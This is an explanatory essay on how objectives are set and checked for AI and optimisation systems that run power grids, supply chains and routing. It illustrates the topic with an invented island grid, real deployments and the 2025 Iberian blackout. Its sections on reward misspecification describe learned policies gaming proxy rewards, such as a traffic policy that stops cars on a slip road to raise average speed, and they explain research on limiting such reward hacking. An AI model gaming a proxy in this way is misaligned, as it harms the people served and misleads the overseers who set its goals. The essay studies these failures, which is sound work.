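# How to Set and Check the Objectives of AI Agents That Run Supply Chains, Power Grids and Transport

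## What these systems decide and how they are told what to want

Running electricity grids, supply chains and transport networks means deciding, every few minutes, hours or days, how much each power plant should produce, how much stock a warehouse should order, and where each truck or repair crew should go. Optimisation software has done much of this work for decades. More recently, grid operators and companies have added AI systems, some of which assess a situation, choose a response and carry it out with little human involvement.

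All of this software needs an *objective*, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. Fuel cost is a common one. The choice matters because the software optimizes the quantity its designers wrote down, even if they intended something else. Cutting fuel cost far enough may eliminate spare capacity, decent service to a remote district, or the time a person would need to step in.

### Dispatch, ordering and routing

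*Dispatch* means deciding how much each power plant produces in each period. Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so production has to match consumption continuously. Dispatchers schedule the plants from a forecast of demand, then correct the schedule as actual demand departs from the forecast. They have to account for plants that burn expensive fuel, plants that take hours to start, and limits on how much power the lines can carry.

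At its simplest, stock ordering is what economists call the newsvendor problem. A seller buys newspapers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come, and will waste papers by buying too many or lose sales by buying too few. Real warehouses face the same trade-off with more complications. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) lists several: goods arrive some time after the order, some spoil, there may be two suppliers to choose between, and customers who find an empty shelf may wait or go elsewhere.

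Routing means choosing paths for vehicles and assigning crews to them. A delivery firm might minimise total distance, subject to the size of its vans, the hours when customers are at home and the legal limits on a driver's day. Routing is difficult because there are so many possible plans. One van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion orders, so no program checks them all. With many vans and crews, a delay to one can also disrupt the plans of the others.

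### The island grid

Besides an objective, each of these problems has *constraints*, the conditions that every acceptable decision must meet, no matter how much they worsen the result. A *decision rule*, by contrast, specifies what to do in each situation, as in "when stock falls below 40 units, order enough to bring it back to 100". Someone can follow that rule for years without knowing what objective it serves or how well.

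An invented island with two districts illustrates the distinction. North uses 60 megawatts (MW) and South uses 40 MW, so total demand is 100 MW. The island's three power plants charge very different prices per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is the energy a plant produces by running at 1 MW for an hour.

| Plant | Maximum output | Cost per MWh | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 MW | $20 | none |
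| B | 60 MW | $50 | none |
| C | 60 MW | $100 | at least 10 MW when on; three hours to start |

Let the three outputs, in MW, be a, b and c. If the objective is the cost of one hour's electricity, the task is to minimize 20a + 50b + 100c. The constraints are that a + b + c = 100, a is between 0 and 80, b is between 0 and 60, and c is either 0 or between 10 and 60.

Plant A is the cheapest, and every megawatt moved from A to B adds $30 an hour, so A should run at its full 80 MW. Plant B can supply the remaining 20 MW, and moving any of that to C would add $50 an hour per megawatt. The cheapest dispatch is therefore A at 80 MW, B at 20 MW and C off, which costs 80 × $20 + 20 × $50 = $2,600 an hour.

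The decision rule "fill the cheapest plant first, then the next cheapest" gives the same answer here without any algebra. The calculation used total demand and ignored how it divides between North and South. It also ignored C's three-hour start, because neither the objective nor the constraints cover anything after this hour.

### Solvers, learned policies and language-model agents

Three kinds of software could run the island. A *classical optimiser* takes the formula above and searches for the outputs that minimise it, often with a proof that no better ones exist. Its objective is written out, so an engineer who wonders why C is off can find the reason in the numbers 20, 50 and 100. A well-built optimiser will normally return the same schedule each time it is given the same inputs.

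A *learned policy* is developed by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. The program runs the island through many simulated days, receives a score after each decision (for example, the negative of the fuel bill, with a deduction for unmet demand) and adjusts itself until the scores stop improving. Nobody writes the resulting decision rule, which is spread across the numerical weights of a neural network. The objective is written down only in the scoring formula used for training.

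The largest documented example is a system that orders stock for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which owns and sells more than 100,000 products on its Tmall platform. Alibaba's earlier learned policies needed a separate model for each group of products. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a replacement that uses one model for all of them and automatically converts the business side's targets for service level and stock turnover into weights in the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a cut of one percentage point in the stockout rate (how often a product is unavailable) is worth about as much as a cut of two days in turnover time (how long goods sit before they sell). Holding stock for one extra day is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the stockout rate by more than about half a point. This weighting is a judgement about how customers' disappointment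 compares with the cost of holding stock, and it now applies to over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

The survey gives a less favourable assessment of the method in general. Off-the-shelf versions are very sensitive to their settings and can produce orders that people struggle to interpret. On some classic inventory problems they have matched good hand-made rules only after extensive tuning, and specialised policies often outperform them.

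A *language-model agent* is a system in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads a situation, decides what to do and acts through software tools. At least part of its objective is a written sentence. China Daily's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a plant manager who typed an instruction into an energy management system called WHES OS. The manager wrote that urgent orders were coming the next afternoon, so production should have priority and the batteries should charge in the morning while power was cheaper. The system produced a complete schedule within seconds. But the instruction didn't specify how much extra cost the manager would accept to prioritise production, or what to give up if morning power turned out not to be cheap. A language model fills these gaps itself, whereas an optimiser would not have run until somebody filled them.

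Zhu Jizhong of South China University of Technology, whose group published a design in *Communications Engineering* for language-model agents that help run power grids, told China Science Daily that the aim was not to replace dispatchers with a general-purpose model. The newspaper's report, *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026), explains that being able to write fluently does not translate directly into being able to dispatch safely. The design therefore constrains the model to the physical limits of lines and equipment, includes checks against sudden failures and lets people take over. Working systems also mix the types. A language-model agent on the island might well decide what to ask and leave the arithmetic to a classical optimiser.

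### How far AI runs these systems at the end of 2026

News reports use the phrase "AI dispatcher" for arrangements that have little in common. Systems that give *advice* propose a plan, and a person decides and issues the orders. Under *supervised action*, the software prepares specific instructions, but each one must pass a check and a person must confirm it. Under *autonomous action*, the software acts, and people handle exceptions or review the results afterwards.

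The best-known grid project of 2026 advises human operators. In July the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched a model for its complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan, which has a capacity on the order of 10 gigawatts (GW). Xinhua's *China unveils first AI operation model for large-scale clean energy base* (2026) credits the model with extending useful river-flow forecasts from about 10 days to 60 and adjusting reservoir operations "in real time", which sounds like control. 新华社's *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”* (2026), a longer Chinese report by the same news agency, describes the model's role more precisely. The model estimates when rain will reach the reservoirs and how much power it could yield, and drafts several operating plans within minutes. If it forecasts sun and strong wind, it suggests holding back hydropower. Zhou Yu, the project's technical lead, said that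 professional staff make the final decisions.

Hangzhou's grid company works in a similar way. During the August heat, a shift leader typed in a warning about an overloaded substation and got back a load map and a plan for rerouting power. The dispatchers then gave the orders. The shift leader said this saved at least half an hour over working it out by hand, according to *迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* in Zhejiang Daily (张, 张 and 张, 2026).

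Much of the American work is at an earlier stage. The U.S. Department of Energy has made the grid one of 26 challenges for its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, and hopes to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. The nearly 300 projects in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) are meant to develop and demonstrate methods. Brookhaven Lab leads one of them, a $14 million effort to build large general-purpose AI models for planning and operating the grid. *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (ASU News, 2026) describes another, a scenario-planning tool. Neither is an agent that controls a live grid. American utilities already use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden,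 2026) found that results that are inconsistent or cannot be audited hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

The clearest case of supervised action is in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, where a dispatch agent has been on trial since February 2026. When several lines fail at once, the agent drafts ways of rerouting the load and scores them on factors such as the number of switches to operate, the load on equipment and the risk to the grid. Its fixed order of preference is to reroute through the main grid first, adjust local lines second and use emergency generators last. 李 (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*, a Hebei Daily report, explains that the designers built in the safety rules as hard constraints, and that every instruction needs a compliance check, a person's confirmation and a full log. By late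 July the agent had dealt with more than 20 abnormal events on the grid. This record is short, and a trial on a new city's modern network is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on an old one.

Shenzhen has gone further. Its model, Lingxi, filters alarms before they reach the dispatch desk. 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, says that signals at one desk fell from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. The newspaper calls the model an assistant, and a person can reject the responses it suggests for the remaining signals. But the model has already decided about the alarms it filters out, because they never reach the dispatcher. This year Lingxi also became part of the "self-healing" process that restores power after a fault on medium-voltage equipment, which now takes 1.5 minutes on average when it succeeds. The report does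 not separate the model's contribution to that figure from that of older automatic switching.

Autonomy is easier to find at the edges of the grid. A virtual power plant is a platform that pools many small resources, such as car batteries and air conditioners, so that an operator can call on them together. China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.428 GW at the end of June, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). That figure measures what operators can call on, not how much of it AI controls. In Chengdu, AI decides when each enrolled car charges and when it sells power back, without anyone approving each charge. The AI works within the driving range and battery level the owner has set, which are constraints in the same sense as in the island example.

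AI most plainly acts alone in company supply chains. By October 2025 Alibaba's learned policy was managing replenishment for every Tmall product that the company owns. According to the survey that reports this, a 2024 pilot on a tenth of the international products that the company had picked as promising reduced both stockouts and turnover time. After the full rollout in April 2025, turnover time was one to two days shorter than in a simulation of the old system, with no rise in stockouts. The comparison used a simulation because no products remained on the old system. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026) reported that software from Atomic, a Boston startup, now automates 90% of purchasing for DoorDash's own shops. The software places daily orders for hundreds of them, and employees handle the exceptions it flags.

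There is less evidence on routing. Gieger and Metzger (2026) write in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that AI in the energy industry already sends out service crews, supplies their spare parts and reschedules operations by itself, but they name no company where this happens.

The difference between shops and control rooms is probably due to the consequences of a mistake. A bad order for crisps costs a little money and can be corrected the next week, whereas a bad switching order can black out a city. People in the Chinese energy industry expect AI to assist and humans to decide for quite some time, according to the Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) report *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026).

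### The case for letting the software act

Speed is the first argument that supporters of more autonomy make. Gieger and Metzger (Metzger runs industry AI at the business-software company SAP) argue that people still carry information between disconnected systems, and that agents could cut the time between noticing a disruption and responding to it from days to minutes. A dispatcher at Xiong'an said that severe faults used to take several hours to work through, sometimes more than ten, and that the agent now delivers a plan within a minute.

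Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, writes that the two American power companies have reported savings of $20 million from better dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasting. For supply chains, Gieger and Metzger cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI agents could lower the cost of goods sold by 4 to 7%. That figure is a projection rather than a reported saving, and SAP has a commercial interest in such estimates because it sells software.

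The argument from complexity is harder to dismiss, because no one can weigh so many participants, power sources and goals in their head every few minutes. Sun Wenliang, who chairs the Yalong River company, says that human experience and separately managed systems can no longer coordinate a complex of that size. *电力如何被调度？* (2026), another report in the Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), counts 290,000 participants in southern China's electricity market and about 87 GW of small-scale solar power in the region, much of which dispatchers can neither see nor control reliably. Long Yun of the southern grid's dispatch centre says that dispatch must now meet four goals together: a secure grid, a balance of supply and demand, lower emissions and an efficient market.

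Still, complexity is a reason to let software draft the plan, but it does not show that software should also carry it out. Sun's company makes the argument from complexity and still leaves the final decision to its staff. Speed puts more pressure on the human step. If drafting takes one minute and confirmation takes ten, the person becomes the bottleneck, and somebody will propose removing them. Gieger and Metzger expect autonomy to grow in roughly this way, with people validating an agent's proposals less often as it learns. Zhu's group also plans to expand in stages, from help with single tasks to coordinated dispatch of a whole grid, but keeps human supervision even in the last stage.

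Gieger and Metzger warn that a badly governed autonomous system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that companies whose agents use similar data and logic could all rush to the same suppliers at once. They do not claim that autonomy alone makes supply chains more resilient.

### What older failures can teach about AI agents

Most documented failures of objectives in grids, supply chains and transport involved older optimisers, market rules or managers with a target to hit, rather than AI agents. Using them as evidence about AI is an argument by analogy, and the analogy holds in one respect but not in others.

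Suppose the island's owners ask for the lowest hourly cost and nothing else. A classical optimiser will leave plant C off. So will a policy trained on fuel bills in a simulator where nothing ever breaks, a manager whose bonus depends on the fuel budget, and a language-model agent that takes the request at face value. The omission is in the owners' request, so a case in which the same omission misled a human manager or a thirty-year-old program is good evidence about the effects of pursuing that objective literally.

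The analogy does not hold for how the decision-maker interprets its instructions. Suppose the owners write, "Run the island as cheaply as you can and keep the lights on." An optimiser cannot use "keep the lights on" until an engineer turns it into a constraint, but a language-model agent can use it straight away. The agent might start C as a precaution, because it learned in training that grids keep reserves, or it might decide that the lights are already on and leave C off. Its interpretation may change with the wording, the other information it is given, or a new version of the underlying model. The agent could be safer than the optimiser in this respect, because it can act on a wish that nobody formalised, but it could also misread the instruction and pursue something nobody wanted.

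These systems also differ in how repeatable their decisions are. An engineer who checks an optimiser's schedule for a given set of inputs knows what it will do with those inputs. A trained policy with frozen weights is usually about as repeatable, though it may behave oddly in conditions its training didn't cover. A language-model agent can start plant C on Monday and leave it off on Tuesday with the same demand and the same instruction. One good run therefore proves little, and finding out how often bad runs occur takes repeated trials of the agents, because the record of older optimisers can't show this.

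## Efficiency as an objective, and what it leaves out

Efficiency is output per unit of input, so it depends on which inputs someone decides to count. Suppose a delivery firm compares two vans over a ten-hour shift. The large van delivers 120 parcels on 30 litres of diesel, and the small van delivers 100 parcels on 20 litres. The small van delivers more parcels per litre (5 versus 4), but the large van delivers more per hour of the driver's time (12 versus 10). The firm has to decide whether to count diesel, the driver's time or some mixture of the two before it can say which van is more efficient.

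The cheapest dispatch on the island grid produced 100 MWh for $2,600, or $26 per MWh. Running plant C at its 10 MW minimum would replace 10 MW from B and raise the cost to $3,100, or $31 per MWh. C takes three hours to start, so if plant A broke down while C was off, B could supply at most 60 MW, and 40 MW of demand would go unmet until C was ready. If C were already running, B and C could ramp up to 120 MW together, enough for both districts. If the owners count only fuel, C wastes $500 an hour and should be off, but that may not be true if they also count this protection.

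### Three ways to get the count wrong

An objective usually contains a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A proxy can leave a quantity out, measure it badly or give it the wrong weight. On the island, any of these faults can switch C off.

The fuel bill doesn't account for spare capacity. Suppose the owners add a credit for spare capacity but measure it by the plants' rated maximum outputs. Those add up to 200 MW and demand is 100 MW, so the measured spare capacity is 100 MW even when C is cold and three hours from producing anything. C stays off because starting it would not increase the credit.

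If they count only spare capacity on running plants, switching C on raises that figure from 40 MW to 100 MW. At a credit of $5 an hour for each megawatt, the extra 60 MW earns $300 and costs $500, so C still stays off. The credit would have to exceed about $8.33 to change the schedule.

Someone who saw only the schedules could not tell these faults apart, but the faults need different repairs. Raising the credit corrects the weight but not the faulty measurement, which stays at 100 MW whatever the plants are doing.

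*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides the faults slightly differently. "Misweighting" means setting a wrong weight. An "ontological" fault means using a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as low average speed for congestion. A "scope" fault means measuring only some places or times. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. This example combines two of the faults above, because the city measures part of the traffic well and leaves out the rest.

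### Why optimisation drives omitted attributes down

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, an omission is harmful even when the proxy covers most of what matters. Their model has four premises.

1. People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. On the island these might be money saved, spare capacity and reliable service to South.
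2. The attributes draw on a shared resource. Once it is fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.
3. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and it rises with each one it counts.
4. The agent changes the world step by step and pushes the proxy as high as it will go. It has no other connection to what people want.

The first theorem holds because the agent would not settle on a state in which some omitted attribute is above its floor. It could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resource on a counted attribute. So if the agent settles anywhere, every omitted attribute must be at its floor.

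On the island, an agent that counts only fuel cost switches C off, which cuts running spare capacity from 100 MW to 40 MW. The theorem does not apply exactly to the island, because the model assumes smooth trade-offs and a plant is either on or off. Even so, the 40 MW remain only because B is a large plant. If B's maximum were 20 MW, the fuel bill would still be $2,600, but there would be no running spare capacity. A manager whose only target is the fuel bill has no reason to keep B's unused capacity in working order.

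Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its floor may not be a bad result. Their second theorem concerns when full optimisation of an incomplete proxy will leave human welfare at or below any chosen level, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the possible states at or above any given level of welfare form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or reduce welfare.

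Diminishing returns are the usual reason that condition would hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the welfare gained from a little more of it, divided by the resource the increase uses. Their sufficient condition is mainly that sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The island's owners might gladly give up a little spare capacity for a first large saving on fuel. As the savings mount and the spare capacity shrinks, each further exchange is worse for them, but the proxy still rewards it.

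### How far the premises hold

The shared resource creates a trade-off only when it is fully in use. A wasteful operation can improve on every measure at once, as when Alibaba's pilot reduced both stockouts and turnover time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommender optimises for only two of four valued attributes, and total welfare rises, levels off and then falls. Good early results from a proxy are therefore weak evidence of what harder optimisation will do.

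The theorem also gives no timescale. It describes where the process ends, and many real systems stop well before that. This is somewhat reassuring for a slow process such as redesigning a supplier network, but very little reassurance for dispatch, where a solver finds the cheapest schedule for three plants almost instantly.

The size of the loss depends on the floors. If a rule guarantees 30 MW of running spare capacity, an agent whose objective omits spare capacity still can't cut it below 30 MW. But floors exist only for attributes that somebody thought to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that engineering and cognitive limits rule out a complete list of what matters. A good designer might come close to one for a shelf of crisps, but the assumption looks safe for a national grid.

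The theorem assumes that the agent has no other connection to human wishes, and this is the assumption that fits current systems least well. A language-model agent might keep C running without being asked, and the theorem would then not apply to it, but nothing guarantees that it will.

### The remedies and their conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work in their model, with further assumptions about smooth functions and returns that do not increase.

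One option is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the counted attributes as people would while the omitted ones stay fixed. This is difficult because the agent has to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed. It can also preserve a poor starting point. If C was running on the first day and demand never changed, holding running spare capacity at 100 MW would keep C on permanently, whether or not the protection was worth $500 an hour.

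People can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. This achieves nothing against a worst-case agent, which could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. The safest course with such an agent is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an agent that gives up omitted attributes only when doing so lets it increase the counted ones. People then put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy, let the agent make a small move, and choose again. Each step is guaranteed to improve the outcome if the agent changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people can react.

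That proviso is hard to reconcile with the case for autonomy, which is largely that agents act quickly. It matters how much an omitted attribute can change between reviews. An agent can switch off plant C in one dispatch interval, whereas dismantling it would take months. A yearly review of the objective might catch the dismantling in time, but it would come too late to prevent the plant being switched off.

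The last remedy combines the other two. The proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, the agent holds everything else fixed, and people reselect the attributes after each step. If the assumptions of both remedies hold, this process converges on the best possible state, which neither remedy achieves alone.

### When average speed replaced travel time

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of stronger optimisation in simulators. In their best-known task, cars from a slip road merge onto a highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learned policy controls the acceleration of a few. The true goal was to keep the average commute short, but the training reward was average speed.

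Raising average speed can make journey times worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 cars travel at 25 metres a second. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 30 and the average is 28.5. The stationary car lowers the average speed by only a twentieth, even though it never finishes its journey.

Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which raised average speed but lengthened the average commute. The policy switched abruptly above a certain network size, so extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted the change. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a *phase transition*. Giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration, with its size fixed, also made the true result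 worse while leaving the proxy roughly unchanged.

The researchers tested nine faulty proxies across traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. With five of them, true results got worse as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. Three of the four traffic proxies failed. The fourth, which penalized acceleration too little, did no harm, so a wrong weight is sometimes tolerable.

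The experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. The network used as the trusted example for the average-speed task had a single hidden layer of four units, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that size is an imperfect measure of capability. The results do show that a better optimiser can find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a designer who tests only the weaker one may approve a bad objective. They do not show that every stronger agent behaves worse.

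### Proxies that fail under optimisation

Average speed was a reasonable proxy before anyone optimised it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this observation into a definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy is *correlated* if its value and the true reward tend to rise and fall together in the situations the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

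In the merging task, the correlation between average speed and the true reward depends on whose driving is sampled. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation when they sampled their own agents, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under human-like driving. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so their driving includes almost no cases where average speed fails as a proxy.

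This suggests letting the agent improve on the base policy without straying far from it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation. D is the chi-squared divergence, which grows as the agent's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and D = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If D rises to 9, the bound falls to −1, and the same proxy gain could come with a substantial true loss.

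In the traffic simulator, where the true reward is negative and closer to zero is better, human-like driving scored −2.28 thousand. A policy trained on average speed alone scored −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse. The best policy trained with an added penalty for departing from human-like driving scored −1.15 thousand, close to the −0.93 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward.

These results are encouraging, but they have two limitations. Laidlaw and colleagues report the score for the best penalty strength they tried, and picking the best requires the true reward, which a designer in the field may be unable to observe. The method also inherits any flaws in the base policy. An agent that stays close to a control room's habits will usually avoid bizarre schedules, but it will also reproduce any risks in those habits.

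### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off power to more than 50 million people. The rules at issue were ordinary regulations and control settings, so the event is evidence about quantities that objectives leave out rather than about AI agents. It is a useful test because investigators have examined it in detail and the omitted quantity, voltage, is not part of fuel costs.

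Europe's grid carries alternating current, so coils and capacitors connected to it take in energy and return it twice in every cycle. *Reactive power* measures this exchange. It does no useful work on average, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Power lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that reactive power cannot travel far without causing large differences in voltage, so each area needs its own means of controlling voltage.

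Large conventional generators can adjust their reactive power smoothly as the voltage changes. Wind and solar plants can too, through the electronics that connect them to the grid, but Spain had them run on a *fixed power factor*, which meant each plant absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity it was producing, whatever the voltage. When a plant cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that day. Only ten conventional plants were providing active voltage control, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west, which had most of the wind and solar plants.

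Half an hour before the collapse, power flows began to oscillate. Following an agreed procedure, operators reconnected lines and reduced exports to France, which damped the oscillations. Both steps also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. From 12:32 the output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 MW, smaller units went offline, and the voltage rose again. Automatic protection systems then began to disconnect plants. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the final sequence.

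| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants disconnected in Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants disconnected in Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants disconnected in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | not given |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco were out | not given |

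Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, began as designed, but its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers removed still more absorption and raised the voltage further, although Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the collapse. The whole sequence in the table took 24 seconds.

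### How much a missing term explains

The panel of 49 experts found no single root cause, but one of its main findings can be described as a missing term in an objective. Plants running at a fixed power factor had controls that took no account of voltage. In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 MW help to control voltage, and the country had no voltage trouble until the collapse of Spain's grid brought down its own. The comparison is rough, because Portugal also held its high-voltage grid to a lower maximum voltage, 420 kilovolts rather than Spain's 435.

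The electricity market's objective left voltage out as well, but the Spanish system operator accounted for it separately. La Tribune's *A Look Back at the Iberian Peninsula Blackout on April 28, 2025* (2026), written by economists, describes how European markets match bids as though the grid were a "copper plate", on which location makes no difference. The system operator then checks whether the lines can carry the result and orders changes if they cannot. In Spain, voltage was also handled at this later stage. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish operator Red Eléctrica, explains that the company set a daily minimum of conventional generation for voltage control.

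The conventional plants had a duty to control voltage, but it carried too little financial weight. Several met the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and the panel found "no economic consequence" for falling short. Providing reactive power has an opportunity cost, as Bialek (2026) notes in *Iberian blackout*, a set of slides on the event. An owner who considered only money therefore had a reason to provide less than the operator asked for, though this does not prove that any owner acted on that incentive. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, mentions another possible explanation, that several plants seem to have kept their manufacturers' default settings.

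Bad measurement contributed too. According to pv magazine, operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount generators were supplying. They also could not see most rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

Other causes had little to do with anybody's objective. They lay in equipment that even an optimiser with a perfect objective would have had to work with. Staff had to switch Spain's shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) by hand and had no time to connect the remaining ones. Some plants had protective settings that disconnected them before the voltage reached the legal limit. A faulty controller at one renewable plant set off the first oscillation.

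Still, voltage was central. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid. The account has gaps because some plant owners had no fault recordings to provide. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not establish why some units disconnected before the blackout. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into the operator and the power companies, which had produced no results by August.

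On this evidence, omitting and underweighting voltage control explains much of why Spain's grid was vulnerable, but much less of why it collapsed on that day and so quickly. The blackout is also not a clear instance of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which requires an optimiser to push the omitted attribute down, because nobody has shown that the pursuit of cheaper power reduced Spain's voltage margins. Bialek comes closest, but offers a personal judgement that Spain concentrated on adding renewable plants and paid too little attention to adapting how it ran the grid.

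The Iberian blackout bears more closely on the remedy of revising the objective in time. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that the Spanish operator had already identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. pv Europe reports that Spain revised the procedure on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

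## Constraints, penalty prices and written rules

When grid operators notice that the objective leaves something out, they can add it as a hard constraint, attach a penalty price to it, place it in a strict order of priority, or write a rule about it in ordinary words. All four methods may produce the same schedule on a quiet day, but they differ when the system can't satisfy everything at once. In one hour on the island grid, for example, plant A has just failed while C is off, so B can supply only 60 of the 100 MW that customers want.

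### Four ways to tell a system that something matters

The island's requirement that a + b + c = 100 is a *hard constraint*, which no schedule may break. In the bad hour no schedule can meet it, so a solver will report that the problem is *infeasible* and return no schedule. That result is correct, but it doesn't help a dispatcher who still has 60 MW to share out. Hard constraints work best for conditions that the system can always meet by doing less, such as the maximum load on a power line.

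A *penalty price* lets the software break a condition and charges it for each unit of the breach. The general form is:

minimise cost + penalty price × violation

On the island, let u be the unmet demand in MW and P the penalty price per MWh. The task is now to minimise 20a + 50b + 100c + P × u, with a + b + c + u = 100. If P is high, the solver runs B at 60 MW in the bad hour and sheds the other 40 MW of load. If P is only $40, leaving demand unmet costs less than running B at $50, so the solver sheds 20 MW on a normal day too, and blacks out the whole island in the bad hour.

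Electricity market operators have to choose many penalty prices. *Markets Protocols Version 1.0* (2026), an American market rulebook, uses the term "violation relaxation limits" for these prices and has sections on how to set them, how they affect dispatch and how to report on them each year.

Under a *strict order of priority*, a lower goal counts only when two schedules tie on every higher goal. If the island's owners rank serving demand above saving fuel, the software will run B at full output in the bad hour, even if B's fuel costs $50,000 per MWh. *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of language-model agents in changing markets, scores rule-following similarly. An agent earns credit for respecting preferences only to the extent that it has kept the non-negotiable rules.

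The drawback is that no saving on a lower goal can justify a loss on a higher one. If the owners put protection against A's failure at the top, C will run all year at an extra $500 an hour, even if A fails only once a century. Engineers often imitate a priority order with penalty prices set far apart, say $1,000 for the least important condition and $1 million for the most important, but this works only while the gaps stay wide.

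When parts of a *written rule* conflict, the reader has to decide what to do. For example, "Keep both districts supplied and stay within the fuel budget" is clear until the budget can't cover supplying both districts. A human dispatcher might then telephone the owners, but a language-model agent may have nobody to ask and have to decide for itself which part of the rule to break.

### Shadow prices and missed compromises

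Every hard constraint has an implied price, even if nobody chose one. A constraint's *shadow price* is how much loosening it by one unit would reduce the lowest achievable cost. On a normal day, raising A's maximum from 80 to 81 MW would move one megawatt from B to A and save $30 an hour, so the shadow price of A's limit is $30 per MWh. The shadow price of C's maximum is zero because C is off, so raising its maximum would change nothing. Reducing demand by one megawatt would save $50 an hour, the cost of B's fuel.

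If the penalty price is above the constraint's shadow price, the solver meets the constraint as though it were a hard one. If the penalty price is lower, the solver breaks the constraint because paying the penalty is cheaper. This is why a $40 penalty for unmet demand failed on a normal day and a $60 penalty would have worked.

The comparison is reliable when costs change smoothly, but plants that are either on or off complicate it. B already provides 40 MW of running spare capacity at no extra cost. Requiring 41 MW would force C on, which would cost $500 an hour. The next 59 MW would then be free, so no single price per megawatt describes how the cost changes.

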